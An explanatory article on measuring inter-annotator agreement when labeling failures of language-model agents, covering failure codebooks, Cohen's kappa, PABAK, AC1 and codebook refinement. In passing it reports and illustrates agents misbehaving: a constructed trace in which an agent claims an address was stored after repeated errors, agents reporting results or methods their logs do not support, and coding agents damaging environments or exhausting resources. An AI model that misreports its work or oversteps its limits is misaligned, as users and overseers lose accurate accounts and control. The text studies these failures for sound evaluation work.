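# Inter-annotator agreement when labeling language-model agent failures

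## What is being labeled when annotators classify an agent's failure?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators working independently give the same material the same labels. In research on language-model agents, the material is the record of a failed run, and the label is a kind of failure. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Some systems split the work among several agents that send each other messages. The final output of a failed run often reveals little about the cause, so researchers read the record, classify the failures they find, and count each category to decide what to repair. These counts are reliable only if the labels are, and researchers usually check a label by seeing whether a second annotator would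 assign the same one.

### Traces and steps

A trace is the full record of one run. It contains the messages, any reasoning the model wrote down, the tool calls and their results. A step is one numbered unit of a trace, such as a message or a tool call.

What counts as one unit depends on the software that recorded the run. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeling tool that reads six trace formats. One format has separate kinds of step for starting an agent, querying a model and executing a tool, while another treats every step as a message. A third can hold a worker agent's whole search, including its thoughts, queries and results, in a single text field, which the tool has to split into cycles before anyone can label the parts. Agreement between two annotators can be measured step by step only if they divide the run in the same places.

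Traces are also long. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used traces that averaged over 15,000 lines of text. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured length in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Its question-answering traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and its software-repair traces about 617,000, and the longest trace had 7.5 million. The software-repair traces had only about 33 steps each, or nearly 19,000 tokens of raw log per step. Annotating one trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of verification brought the total to almost two hours.

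Shorter logs are not much quicker to label. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs of 5 to 130 entries, and their three experts spent about 84 hours on them. The experts spent part of that time checking things outside the logs. If an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the fact was there.

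An annotator can read an agent's entire final report and still miss the failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research tasks and write up the results, describes agents that report results their code does not produce or methods their logs show they never ran. An annotator can catch these failures only by comparing the report with the logs and files.

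### Codebooks

A codebook is a written list of failure categories, with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. The best-known one for agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 categories in three groups. Cemri and colleagues built it after six experts had read roughly 150 traces without predefined categories.

| Group | What goes wrong | Categories |
|---|---|---|
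| System design issues | The design of the system, its prompts or its handling of the conversation | Disobey task specification; disobey role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; unaware of termination conditions |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication and coordination during the run | Conversation reset; fail to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignored other agent's input; reasoning-action mismatch |
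| Task verification | Checking of the result, or the decision to stop | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Each category has a definition of about one sentence. Step repetition means unnecessarily repeating steps the system has already completed. Information withholding means that an agent fails to share information that could affect another agent's decisions. In one published example, an agent in charge of a phone service has information about the required username format but does not share it with the supervising agent, which then repeatedly fails to log in.

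Many of these categories name a cause, while a trace mostly shows behavior. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can look alike on the surface. When an agent acts without a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored a message containing it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation history. These are three different categories, two in one group and one in another.

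Other codebooks divide failures into different categories. Deshpande and colleagues file repeated tool calls under "Resource Abuse", which belongs to their group of planning and coordination errors. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair failed runs, reduced MAST to four categories, one of which combines step repetition with the failure to recognize when to stop. Huang and colleagues supply no fixed list and let users write their own questions and labels. An agreement figure for one codebook therefore does not carry over to another, even if both describe the same behavior.

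### Three decisions about one trace

Studies ask annotators for up to three decisions, and a figure for one of them says little about the other two.

One decision is which categories are present. The annotator marks every category in the codebook that applies, which is called multi-label annotation. A second decision is which category is primary, meaning most responsible for the failure. The third is where the failure began, either at which step or with which agent.

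Luan and colleagues had annotators label 536 failed runs of web tasks. For each run, annotators marked every applicable category, chose one as primary, and identified the earliest step where the trace gives evidence of an error that someone could act on and that connects to the eventual failure. The primary category is the one that gives the best-supported signal for a repair at that step. In their guide, Luan and colleagues warn annotators not to treat it as the unique root cause.

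Zhang and colleagues asked annotators only for the responsible agent, the step, and a reason in plain language. They formally defined the location as that of the earliest decisive error. A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving everything before it unchanged and adjusting what follows accordingly, would make the run succeed.

The annotation guideline was looser than the formula. Annotators were to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and only then choose a step. The most serious mistake may come after the earliest decisive one. If one agent makes a small decisive error at step 3 and another makes a glaring one at step 9, the first agent is at fault under the formula and the second under the guideline. The guideline also didn't require annotators to rerun anything, so they had to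 judge the effect of a correction from the log.

Annotators can also locate a failure by working backward. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error, and asked what earlier decision led to that step. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error or when the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions.

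A run can contain faults even if it succeeds as a whole. Huang and colleagues show a run in which the agent answers a trivia question correctly after eight wasted search cycles and a contradictory check. In that check, the agent identifies a man as a software engineer in its reasoning but confirms him as an actor in its answer. An annotator who labels whole runs would record a success, while one who labels steps would record several faults.

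### A constructed trace

The following trace is invented for illustration. The agent works with an order system through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The API includes a lookup that returns the stored address.

| Step | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | A request to change the delivery address on an order and confirm that the system has stored the new one |
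| 2 | Tool call | The agent sends the new address to the API |
| 3 | Tool result | Error: request could not be processed |
| 4 | Tool call | The same call with the same parameters |
| 5 | Tool result | The same error |
| 6 | Tool call | The same call with the same parameters |
| 7 | Tool result | The same error |
| 8 | Final message | The agent reports that the system has stored the new address |

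The agent never uses the lookup, and the order still carries the old address. Suppose two careful readers label this run with MAST.

Reader A applies two labels, "step repetition" and "no or incomplete verification". She makes step repetition primary because the agent failed by repeating a call that did not work, and its false report only hid that failure. She places the start of the failure at step 4.

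Reader B marks only "no or incomplete verification." He rules out "step repetition" because its definition covers steps already completed, and this call never went through. Retrying after a vague error is also ordinary practice. He thinks the failure begins at step 8, where an honest message would have let the user sort the matter out.

The two readers share one category but differ on the primary label and the location. Neither was careless. A third reader could argue for premature termination, since the agent stopped before meeting the objective.

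A more precise codebook would help with some of this. Luan and colleagues found repetition especially open to interpretation, so they wrote a rule for it. Repetition counts only once it is clear from the trace that the current plan cannot succeed, and a single justified retry does not count. Under that rule, step 4 is excusable and Reader A would have to choose step 6 instead. She and Reader B could still disagree about whether two identical errors are enough to show that the plan cannot succeed.

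The decisive-error test does not settle the location either, because the error message is too vague to show whether the request at step 2 was malformed or the order system was down throughout. If the request was malformed, correcting it would have saved the run, so the decisive error is at step 2, which neither reader chose. If the system was down, no correction by the agent would have changed the address, so the run has no decisive error.

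### Agreement without an answer key

Annotators have no answer key for agent failures. Cemri and colleagues name the difficulty of verifying the true root cause as one of the main obstacles to labeling multi-agent runs. Researchers can still measure how often annotators agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) attributes the appeal of agreement to convenience, since anyone with two or more labels per item can calculate it, whether or not a true answer is available. Annotation teams then often treat agreement as a stand-in for the truth, for example by using the majority label as if it were correct.

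Using agreement as a stand-in for correctness conflates reliability with validity. Reliability is the extent to which annotators give the same label, and validity is the extent to which the label is right. Inter-rater agreement is evidence of reliability. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) defines validity as the degree to which an annotation measures the phenomenon it claims to measure. The paper is about labeling emotions, where the truth is at least as hard to establish as it is for agent failures.

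Low agreement is still informative. If one annotator marks step repetition and another does not, either one of them is mistaken or the definition is unclear about that case. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists ambiguity in the task, several valid interpretations and inconsistent annotators as possible causes, and recommends examining the pattern of disagreements to find which parts of the guidelines need work.

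High agreement is only limited evidence that labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake. Two readers who see only steps 1 and 8 of the constructed trace will both wrongly call the run a success. The same would happen to annotators who read only the final reports in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Annotators who see the full trace could also agree on a wrong label if they all read a definition too broadly.

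There is some evidence of this from real annotation. Luan and colleagues had three trained annotators independently label each of the 536 runs, then had a fourth review the complete traces and the earlier labels. The fourth annotator removed 16 "task-constraint violation" labels that all three had assigned. The fourth annotator may have been wrong in some of those cases, since there is no answer key for that opinion either.

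### Who agrees with whom, and who decides

Annotators can be people or language models. A model annotator receives the trace and the codebook and assigns the categories. When models annotate too, "agreement" can refer to three different comparisons.

Human–human agreement shows whether people can apply a codebook consistently. Human–model agreement shows how closely a model reproduces a person's labels, so it tests the model only to the extent that those labels are trustworthy. Model–model agreement shows whether two models assign the same labels, and it can be high because they make the same mistakes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) relies on model–model agreement, with four models labeling the same traces to test a draft codebook.

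Readers need to know whose labels an agreement figure compares. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), one of the two reviewers in the main labeling process was a language model, so the study reports the result as human–LLM agreement and calls it auxiliary evidence. For a human-only check, a second person labeled 150 failure episodes, 50 steps without failures and 80 records from the literature, without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output.

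A dataset usually needs one final label per decision, and adjudication is the process of choosing it when annotators disagree. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of labels for sentence pairs, describes the conventional method, in which annotators discuss their reasons and converge on one label. Any label that someone changes during this process counts as an error. So if Reader A persuades Reader B to give up a defensible reading, that reading is counted as an error.

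Zhang and colleagues also used discussion. Each expert labeled a share of the logs and flagged the uncertain cases, which made up 15% to 30% depending on the expert. The group discussed those cases until everyone agreed, without a majority vote, and the experts then checked one another's work. Luan and colleagues instead let their fourth annotator overrule the other three.

Adjudication is designed to remove disagreement, so measuring independent agreement requires the labels from before adjudication. Both *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* and Luan and colleagues calculate it that way. The final labels can differ considerably from the initial ones. In Luan and colleagues' study, the final answer matched all three annotators' submissions on the exact set of categories, the primary category and the location in 187 of the 536 runs. In 100 runs, it matched none of the three submissions.

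## How is agreement calculated, and why can high percentage agreement give a low kappa?

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of labeling decisions on which two annotators agree. Some of that agreement would occur even if the annotators ignored the traces. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Suppose two members each answer "appropriate" in 80% of cases, each picking the cases at random. Both would answer "appropriate" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "inappropriate" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% of cases by chance.

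The problem grows when a failure category is rare. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that raters can reach high percentage agreement by agreeing on the common negative cases. If two annotators each assign a category to a random 5% of traces, they agree on 90.5% of traces on average.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Suppose two annotators each decide whether 100 traces contain a particular failure category. Each marks five traces, three of which the other also marks.

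| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A does not | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The observed agreement, Po, is (3 + 93)/100 = 0.96.

The expected agreement, Pe, is how often the two annotators would agree if each kept the same rate of marking but chose traces independently. Both would mark a trace with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would mark it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Adding these gives Pe = 0.905.

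The annotators therefore agree 0.055 more than chance predicts. The most they could have exceeded chance by is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Kappa is the first number divided by the second:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

For a yes/no decision, Po − Pe is also twice the difference between the share of traces that both annotators mark and the share that both would mark by chance. Here that is 2 × (0.03 − 0.0025) = 0.055. So kappa is negative only if the annotators mark fewer of the same traces than they would by chance. When a category is rare, that usually means they have no marked traces in common.

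In this calculation, "chance" agreement means the agreement expected from the two annotators' label frequencies alone. It does not imply that either annotator guessed.

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, as long as the same number of annotators label each trace. It uses the same formula but calculates observed agreement and chance agreement differently.

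With more than two annotators, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a trace, averaged over traces. If two of three annotators mark a category and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so that trace contributes 1/3.

Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from one set of label frequencies, averaged over all annotators. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) explains that it extends an older statistic, Scott's pi, which treats annotators as if they shared the same frequencies. Using shared rather than separate frequencies matters when one annotator marks many more traces than another. Suppose A marks 10 of 100 traces and B marks those 10 plus 20 more, so they agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa uses their separate rates of 10% and 30% and comes to 0.41, while Scott's pi uses the average rate of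 20% and comes to 0.38.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels given to the same trace. De is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of trace. Because the calculation works on pairs of labels, annotators can skip traces. A trace with four labels contributes more pairs than a trace with two, and a trace with one label contributes none.

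Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, because the researcher chooses how far apart any two labels are. If three annotators place the start of a failure at steps 4, 5 and 12, the researcher can treat steps 4 and 5 as closer than steps 4 and 12. If annotators choose sets of categories, the researcher can use a distance that gives partial credit when the sets overlap.

When two annotators give yes/no labels and none are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi. In the 100-trace example, alpha is 0.581, while pi and Cohen's kappa are both 0.579. Switching from kappa to pi or alpha therefore does not fix a low score on a rare category. Quarfoot and Levine, in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, find that Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also limited when items are unevenly distributed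 across categories.

### Why kappa falls when a category is rare

Now suppose the category is common. Each annotator marks 50 of the 100 traces, and 48 of the traces they mark are the same. They still disagree on four traces, so observed agreement is 96%. Expected agreement is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92.

Kappa is 0.92 for the common category and 0.58 for the rare one because four disagreements are a much larger share of the marks in the rare category. Each annotator marked the common category 50 times, and the other agreed with 48 of those marks. Each marked the rare category five times, and the other agreed with three.

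Gwet derives a formula that separates the annotators' accuracy from the prevalence of the category. Suppose each annotator classifies 98% of traces correctly, whether or not the category is present, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 96% of traces at any prevalence. But their kappa falls from 0.92 when half the traces contain the category to 0.69 when 5% do and 0.32 when 1% do, even though their accuracy is unchanged.

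An annotator's positive marks become less reliable as the failure becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 50%, 98% of them are correct. At 5%, about 72% are correct, and at 1%, only a third are, because mistakes on the many unaffected traces outnumber the real cases. The annotator would then report the failure in about 3% of traces when the true figure is 1%. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to count that failure, and it can't be detected from observed agreement.

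Many papers treat a low kappa on a rare category as a statistical artifact, usually called the "kappa paradox" or "prevalence paradox". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compares language models' labels with people's. Gemini-3-Flash's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of these violations.

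*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. Three language models labeled the same answers, and all three almost always marked one label "false". Their percentage agreement was high but kappa was low, which the paper takes to mean that the models did not agree on which answers should have the label.

The second reading is closer to what kappa measures. Because violations are rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot, but a negative value still means that the model and the person agreed on fewer violations than would be expected by chance. Those two kappas therefore give *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* no evidence that the model can find the rare violations that people find.

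Kappa is unstable when a label is rare, though. If the two annotators in the first example had agreed on four of their five marks instead of three, kappa would have been 0.79. If they had agreed on two, it would have been 0.37. Whether high or low, a kappa based on five marks each is weak evidence of how good the codebook is.

In the extreme case, one annotator uses only one label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 where this happened. If A marks no traces, the observed agreement is the share of traces B also leaves unmarked, which is the same as the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 0 whether B marks one trace or fifty, so it can't show whether A missed the category or B marked it where it was absent.

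### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Two alternatives give higher values for rare categories by changing the expected agreement.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that labels assigned by chance would be spread evenly over the available categories. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance from language models, gives the formula as (kPo − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of categories. For a yes/no decision this is 2Po − 1, so both 96% examples have a PABAK of 0.92.

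AC1 rests on a different account of chance. Gwet argues that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them does not know the answer and picks at random, which happens on only some items. On a yes/no decision, a random pick matches the other annotator's label half the time. Gwet then estimates how often random picks occur from how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the average rate at which the annotators mark the category, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and close to 0 when the category is very rare. Half of that is the expected agreement:

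Pe = 2p(1 − p)

For the rare category, Pe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.96. For the common category, Pe is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.92. The same four disagreements give a slightly higher AC1 for the rare category. The last column below adds a case in which two annotators each mark five traces but never the same one.

| | Rare category | Common category | Rare category, no shared marks |
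|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 3 | 48 | 0 |
| Only one marks it | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 93 | 48 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the main objection to both alternatives. These annotators found no failures in common, yet their PABAK is 0.80 and their AC1 is 0.89. A study that used the labels to find examples of the failure would get an entirely different set from each annotator.

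PABAK also adds no information to observed agreement, because for a fixed number of categories it is the same measure on another scale. For the same observed agreement, it rises with the number of categories in the codebook. If annotators choose one primary label per trace and agree on 80% of traces, PABAK is 0.60 with two categories and 0.78 with fourteen, even if the annotators never use twelve of the fourteen.

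Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation in which 95% of items have the trait and each rater picks at random 5% of the time. Cohen's kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. But the simulation used the assumption behind AC1 that raters are always right when they don't pick at random, so two raters who were both certain could never disagree. Annotators of agent failures often disagree when both are certain, as Readers A and B did over whether a failed API call counts as a completed step.

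In Gwet's own example of the paradox, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative and agree on 94.4% of them. Scott's pi is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the low value hard to justify when the raters agree so often. However, one rater calls two people negative, the other calls five people negative, and they never choose the same person. If "negative" were the failure a study was looking for, −0.03 would be the more useful figure.

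Papers differ in which agreement statistics they report. *RupeeBias* reports PABAK and omits kappa because its validators accepted nearly all the translations they checked. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also omits kappa and reports observed agreement, PABAK and AC1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports observed agreement, kappa and AC1. Reporting several statistics is better than reporting only the highest, but reporting the four counts behind them is even more useful, because readers can calculate all of these statistics from the counts.

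### A real case with 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.067

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, annotated the agents' traces. It first labeled nodes, which are operations such as stating a hypothesis, running a test or interpreting a result. It then added edges to show how the nodes relate, such as which test addresses which hypothesis. The researchers searched these graphs for failures and found that agents collected evidence but never used it in 68% of traces.

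Three experts reviewed the model's existing annotations in 25 traces and judged most of them correct. The study reports the following agreement for each pair of experts.

| Pair of experts | Decisions | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, 1 and 2 | 542 | 92.1% | −0.014 | 0.841 |
| Nodes, 1 and 3 | 416 | 94.5% | 0.197 | 0.889 |
| Nodes, 2 and 3 | 415 | 98.8% | −0.006 | 0.976 |
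| Edges, 1 and 2 | 433 | 86.8% | −0.005 | 0.737 |
| Edges, 1 and 3 | 343 | 88.0% | 0.233 | 0.761 |
| Edges, 2 and 3 | 343 | 95.6% | −0.005 | 0.913 |
| Overall | 2,492 | 92.6% | 0.067 | 0.853 |

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the extreme prevalence of "correct" and cite PABAK as confirmation that disagreements are rare. Disagreements are rare, but PABAK adds no evidence of this because it is the 92.6% agreement rescaled. In one place, the appendix gives the unrescaled 92.6% as the PABAK.

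If agreeing with the model means accepting its label, the published figures imply that the two experts never rejected the same label. Expert 1 agreed with the model on 92.8% of 543 nodes and so rejected 39 labels. Expert 2 agreed on 99.3% of 542 and rejected four. The experts disagreed with each other on 43 of the 542 nodes they both reviewed, which is the total expected if no rejections overlapped. These counts also reproduce the published kappa of −0.014.

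The same calculation for edges gives 56 rejections by Expert 1 and one by Expert 2, with no label rejected by both. The node figures for Experts 1 and 3 fit 26 rejections by Expert 1 and three by Expert 3, with all three of those labels rejected by both. Because of this overlap, their kappa is higher, at 0.197.

The experts therefore agree that the model's labels are mostly acceptable, but the study has much less evidence that they agree on which labels are wrong. Expert 1 was also far stricter than Expert 2, which the overall 92.6% doesn't show. These differences matter most for the edges between nodes, where agreement was lower, because the researchers used those edges to detect unused evidence and several other failures.

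### Pooled, averaged and per-category kappas

The overall kappa of 0.067 is the plain average of the six values above it. The study could instead have pooled all the decisions into one table and calculated a single kappa. Averaging and pooling can give very different results, and pooling can produce apparent agreement where none exists.

Suppose two annotators label 100 traces for two categories. Each marks category X in 90% of traces and category Y in 10%, and they make their choices independently. For X, both mark 81 traces and both leave one unmarked, so observed agreement is 82%. Expected agreement, which assumes independent choices, is also 82%, so kappa is 0. For Y, both mark one trace and both leave 81 unmarked, so observed and expected agreement are again 82% and kappa is 0.

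When all 200 decisions are pooled into one table, observed agreement is still 82%. Each annotator marked 100 of the 200 decisions, 90 for X and 10 for Y, so the overall marking rate is 50% and expected agreement falls to 50%. The pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

The annotators share only the knowledge that X is common and Y is rare, which they could have learned without opening a trace. The pooled figure counts this knowledge as agreement about the traces. The same error can occur when pooling across a codebook's fourteen categories if their prevalence varies widely, or across two agent systems if a failure is frequent in one and rare in the other.

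Averages avoid this error but can hide how much categories differ. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports an average kappa of 0.30 for Gemini-3-Flash across four kinds of violation, but the individual kappas are 0.85, 0.37, −0.01 and −0.02. A reader who saw only the average would not learn that the model is reliable on file reading and may be useless on two of the others. An average also gives a category with three marks the same weight as one with three hundred.

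A paper must therefore say whether its kappa is pooled, averaged or for a single category. A paper that makes claims about individual failure categories needs to report the kappa for each category and how many times each annotator marked that category.

### Verbal scales

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, most commonly using the scale from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977).

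| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their benchmarks were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* instead cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and adds that many texts require 0.80.

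The terms also don't account for prevalence. With four disagreements in 100 traces for each category, agreement is "moderate" for the rare category and "almost perfect" for the common one. If the annotators had agreed on one more trace for the rare category, its agreement would have been "substantial".

Landis and Koch's labels are even less informative when applied to statistics other than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the labels do not fit AC1. The same reasoning applies to PABAK, although *RupeeBias* calls its PABAK results "almost perfect". If two annotators each mark 5% of traces at random, their expected PABAK is 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, while their expected kappa is 0.

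*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) suggests setting a target for agreement before annotation begins, based on how the labels will be used. The advice concerns agreement between a model and reference labels, but it suits human annotators too. A team looking for a few examples of a failure to discuss can tolerate many disagreements, but a team comparing how often each of two agents has a particular failure needs labels whose errors are smaller than the difference it hopes to detect.

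### Confidence intervals

A kappa calculated from a sample of traces is an estimate, and another sample would give a different value. A 95% confidence interval is a range of kappa values compatible with the data. If we drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true kappa.

*Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* gives a simple formula for the standard error, which measures how much kappa would typically vary between samples:

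SE = √[Po(1 − Po) / n] / (1 − Pe)

For the rare category in the 100-trace example, the standard error is 0.0196/0.095, or about 0.21. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 0.17 to 0.98, which covers "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. A hundred traces are therefore far too few for this category. They are plenty for the common category, where the standard error is only 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

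Even these intervals can be too narrow in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 95% prevalence, the actual variance of kappa in samples of 20 items was almost five times the average estimate from a standard formula. With 100 items, the two were nearly equal. An agreement check on agent failures could plausibly use only 20 traces, because each one takes a long time to label.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions about the same trace are not. If one annotator thinks a tool was working and another thinks it was down, they will probably disagree about the first retry, the second retry and the final message because of that one difference. Counting these disagreements as three separate pieces of evidence makes the estimate seem more precise than it is.

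In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, Experts 1 and 2 both reviewed 542 nodes and 433 edges. These 975 decisions came from 25 traces, an average of 39 per trace. The study does not report how strongly disagreements clustered within traces. If the correlation within a trace were 0.1, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + 38 × 0.1 = 4.8. The 975 decisions would then be equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and a confidence interval for observed agreement would be more than twice as wide. The total of 2,492 across the three pairs of experts overstates the evidence further, because each expert's verdicts are counted in two pairs.

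A common solution is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For 25 traces, it works as follows:

1. Draw 25 traces at random from the original 25, putting each one back after drawing it. Some traces will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every step and every annotator's labels for each trace drawn.
3. Calculate kappa for this new sample.
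4. Repeat the process several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole traces keeps related decisions together, which avoids the false precision that comes from resampling individual steps. If a dataset contains several runs of the same task, the researcher should resample tasks and include all the runs of each one, since a confusing task can cause the same disagreement in every run.

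The bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of examples. If a category appears in only one of 25 traces, about 36% of the resamples will contain no example of it. In those resamples, both annotators have left every trace unmarked, so expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). A paper should report how often this happened, because silently dropping those resamples would make the interval look more reliable than it is.

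Resampling traces also leaves the annotators fixed. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that uncertainty comes from the choice of both raters and items, and that earlier variance estimators covered only the items. The interval for a study with three experts describes how those three would agree on other traces. It does not cover how agreement might change if a different expert replaced the one who rejected 39 labels.

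## How is a codebook refined until annotators agree, and what does the final kappa mean?

A low kappa means that annotators applied the codebook differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. They may have been careless, or the definitions may allow more than one reasonable label for some cases. Research teams usually try to fix the definitions first. They label some traces separately, discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and repeat the process on new traces, often until kappa is high enough to publish. The final kappa therefore depends on the definitions, the people who wrote them and when the team decided to stop.

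### Drafting the categories

Cemri and colleagues drafted MAST using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of testing ones chosen in advance. They first picked five multi-agent systems that differed in purpose and structure. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld operates simulated apps such as email and a music player, and AG2 worked on mathematics problems. The team collected more than 30 traces from each system.

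Six experts then read the traces using open coding, in which an annotator marks a passage, gives it a short label of their own and writes a memo about it. For the constructed trace about the delivery address, the labels might be "sends the same request three times", "never looks up the stored address" and "claims success after an error". Annotators compare each new label with the existing ones and stop when they learn nothing new from further traces. They then group related labels into draft categories. For example, "sends the same request three times" might join similar labels from other traces under step repetition.

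Each expert spent over 20 hours on this. If the six divided the 150 traces evenly, each had about 48 minutes per trace, somewhat more than the 30 to 40 minutes that Deshpande and colleagues needed. If every expert read every trace, each had about eight minutes per trace, and the traces averaged 15,000 lines. The experts therefore probably divided the traces, in which case most of them knew most of the material only through their colleagues' notes.

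Open coding produces a list of categories but no evidence that two people would apply them the same way, because annotators share notes as they work and can invent a new label whenever no existing one fits. To find out whether the categories are clear, they have to label the same traces independently.

### Revising the draft

The usual procedure is a cycle:

1. Two or more annotators independently label the same traces with the current codebook.
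2. They calculate agreement before discussing anything.
3. They go through the disagreements and work out what caused each one.
4. They edit the codebook.
5. They relabel the old traces to check that the edits settle the disputed cases, then return to step 1 with new traces.

The annotators can test whether agreement has improved only by labeling new traces. They have already talked through the answers for the old ones, so they would agree on those even if the new definitions were useless to anyone else.

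The smallest edit is to rewrite a definition. Adding "or already attempted without success" to MAST's definition of step repetition would settle the dispute between Readers A and B in Reader A's favor. A team can also add a category, such as one for claiming success after a visible error. MAST has no such category, so both readers filed the agent's false report under missing verification. If one category covers two different failures, the team can split it.

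Merging two categories is a more direct way to raise agreement. Suppose that in 20 of 100 traces, one agent acts without information that another agent had. Two annotators notice all 20 cases, and each labels ten as information withholding and ten as ignored input, but they choose the same category in only 12 traces, six of each kind. For information withholding, both annotators mark six traces and each marks four that the other doesn't, so kappa is 0.56. If the team merges the two categories, the annotators agree on all 20 traces and kappa is 1.

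Merging two categories can raise agreement without either annotator reading the traces any better. The merged category gives a reliable count of cases where information did not get through, but a developer can no longer tell whether to change the agent that sends it or the agent that receives it. Cemri and colleagues keep the categories separate to preserve such distinctions, although similar categories may then be confused. In their analysis, some pairs of categories with similar symptoms had correlations of up to 0.63, and they warn that an automated annotator might be confusing distinct causes. The correlations do not prove confusion, because two kinds of failure can also tend to occur in the same run.

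Deleting a category removes every disagreement about it. During refinement, Cemri and colleagues dropped efficiency to focus MAST on whether agents complete their tasks correctly. In one AppWorld trace, two agents spent ten rounds of conversation retrieving the first ten songs of a playlist one at a time, although a single request could have returned all ten. An annotator who considers this the main problem with the run has no MAST category for it. Kappa does not reflect the omission because it compares only labels in the codebook.

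### MAST's rounds of independent labeling

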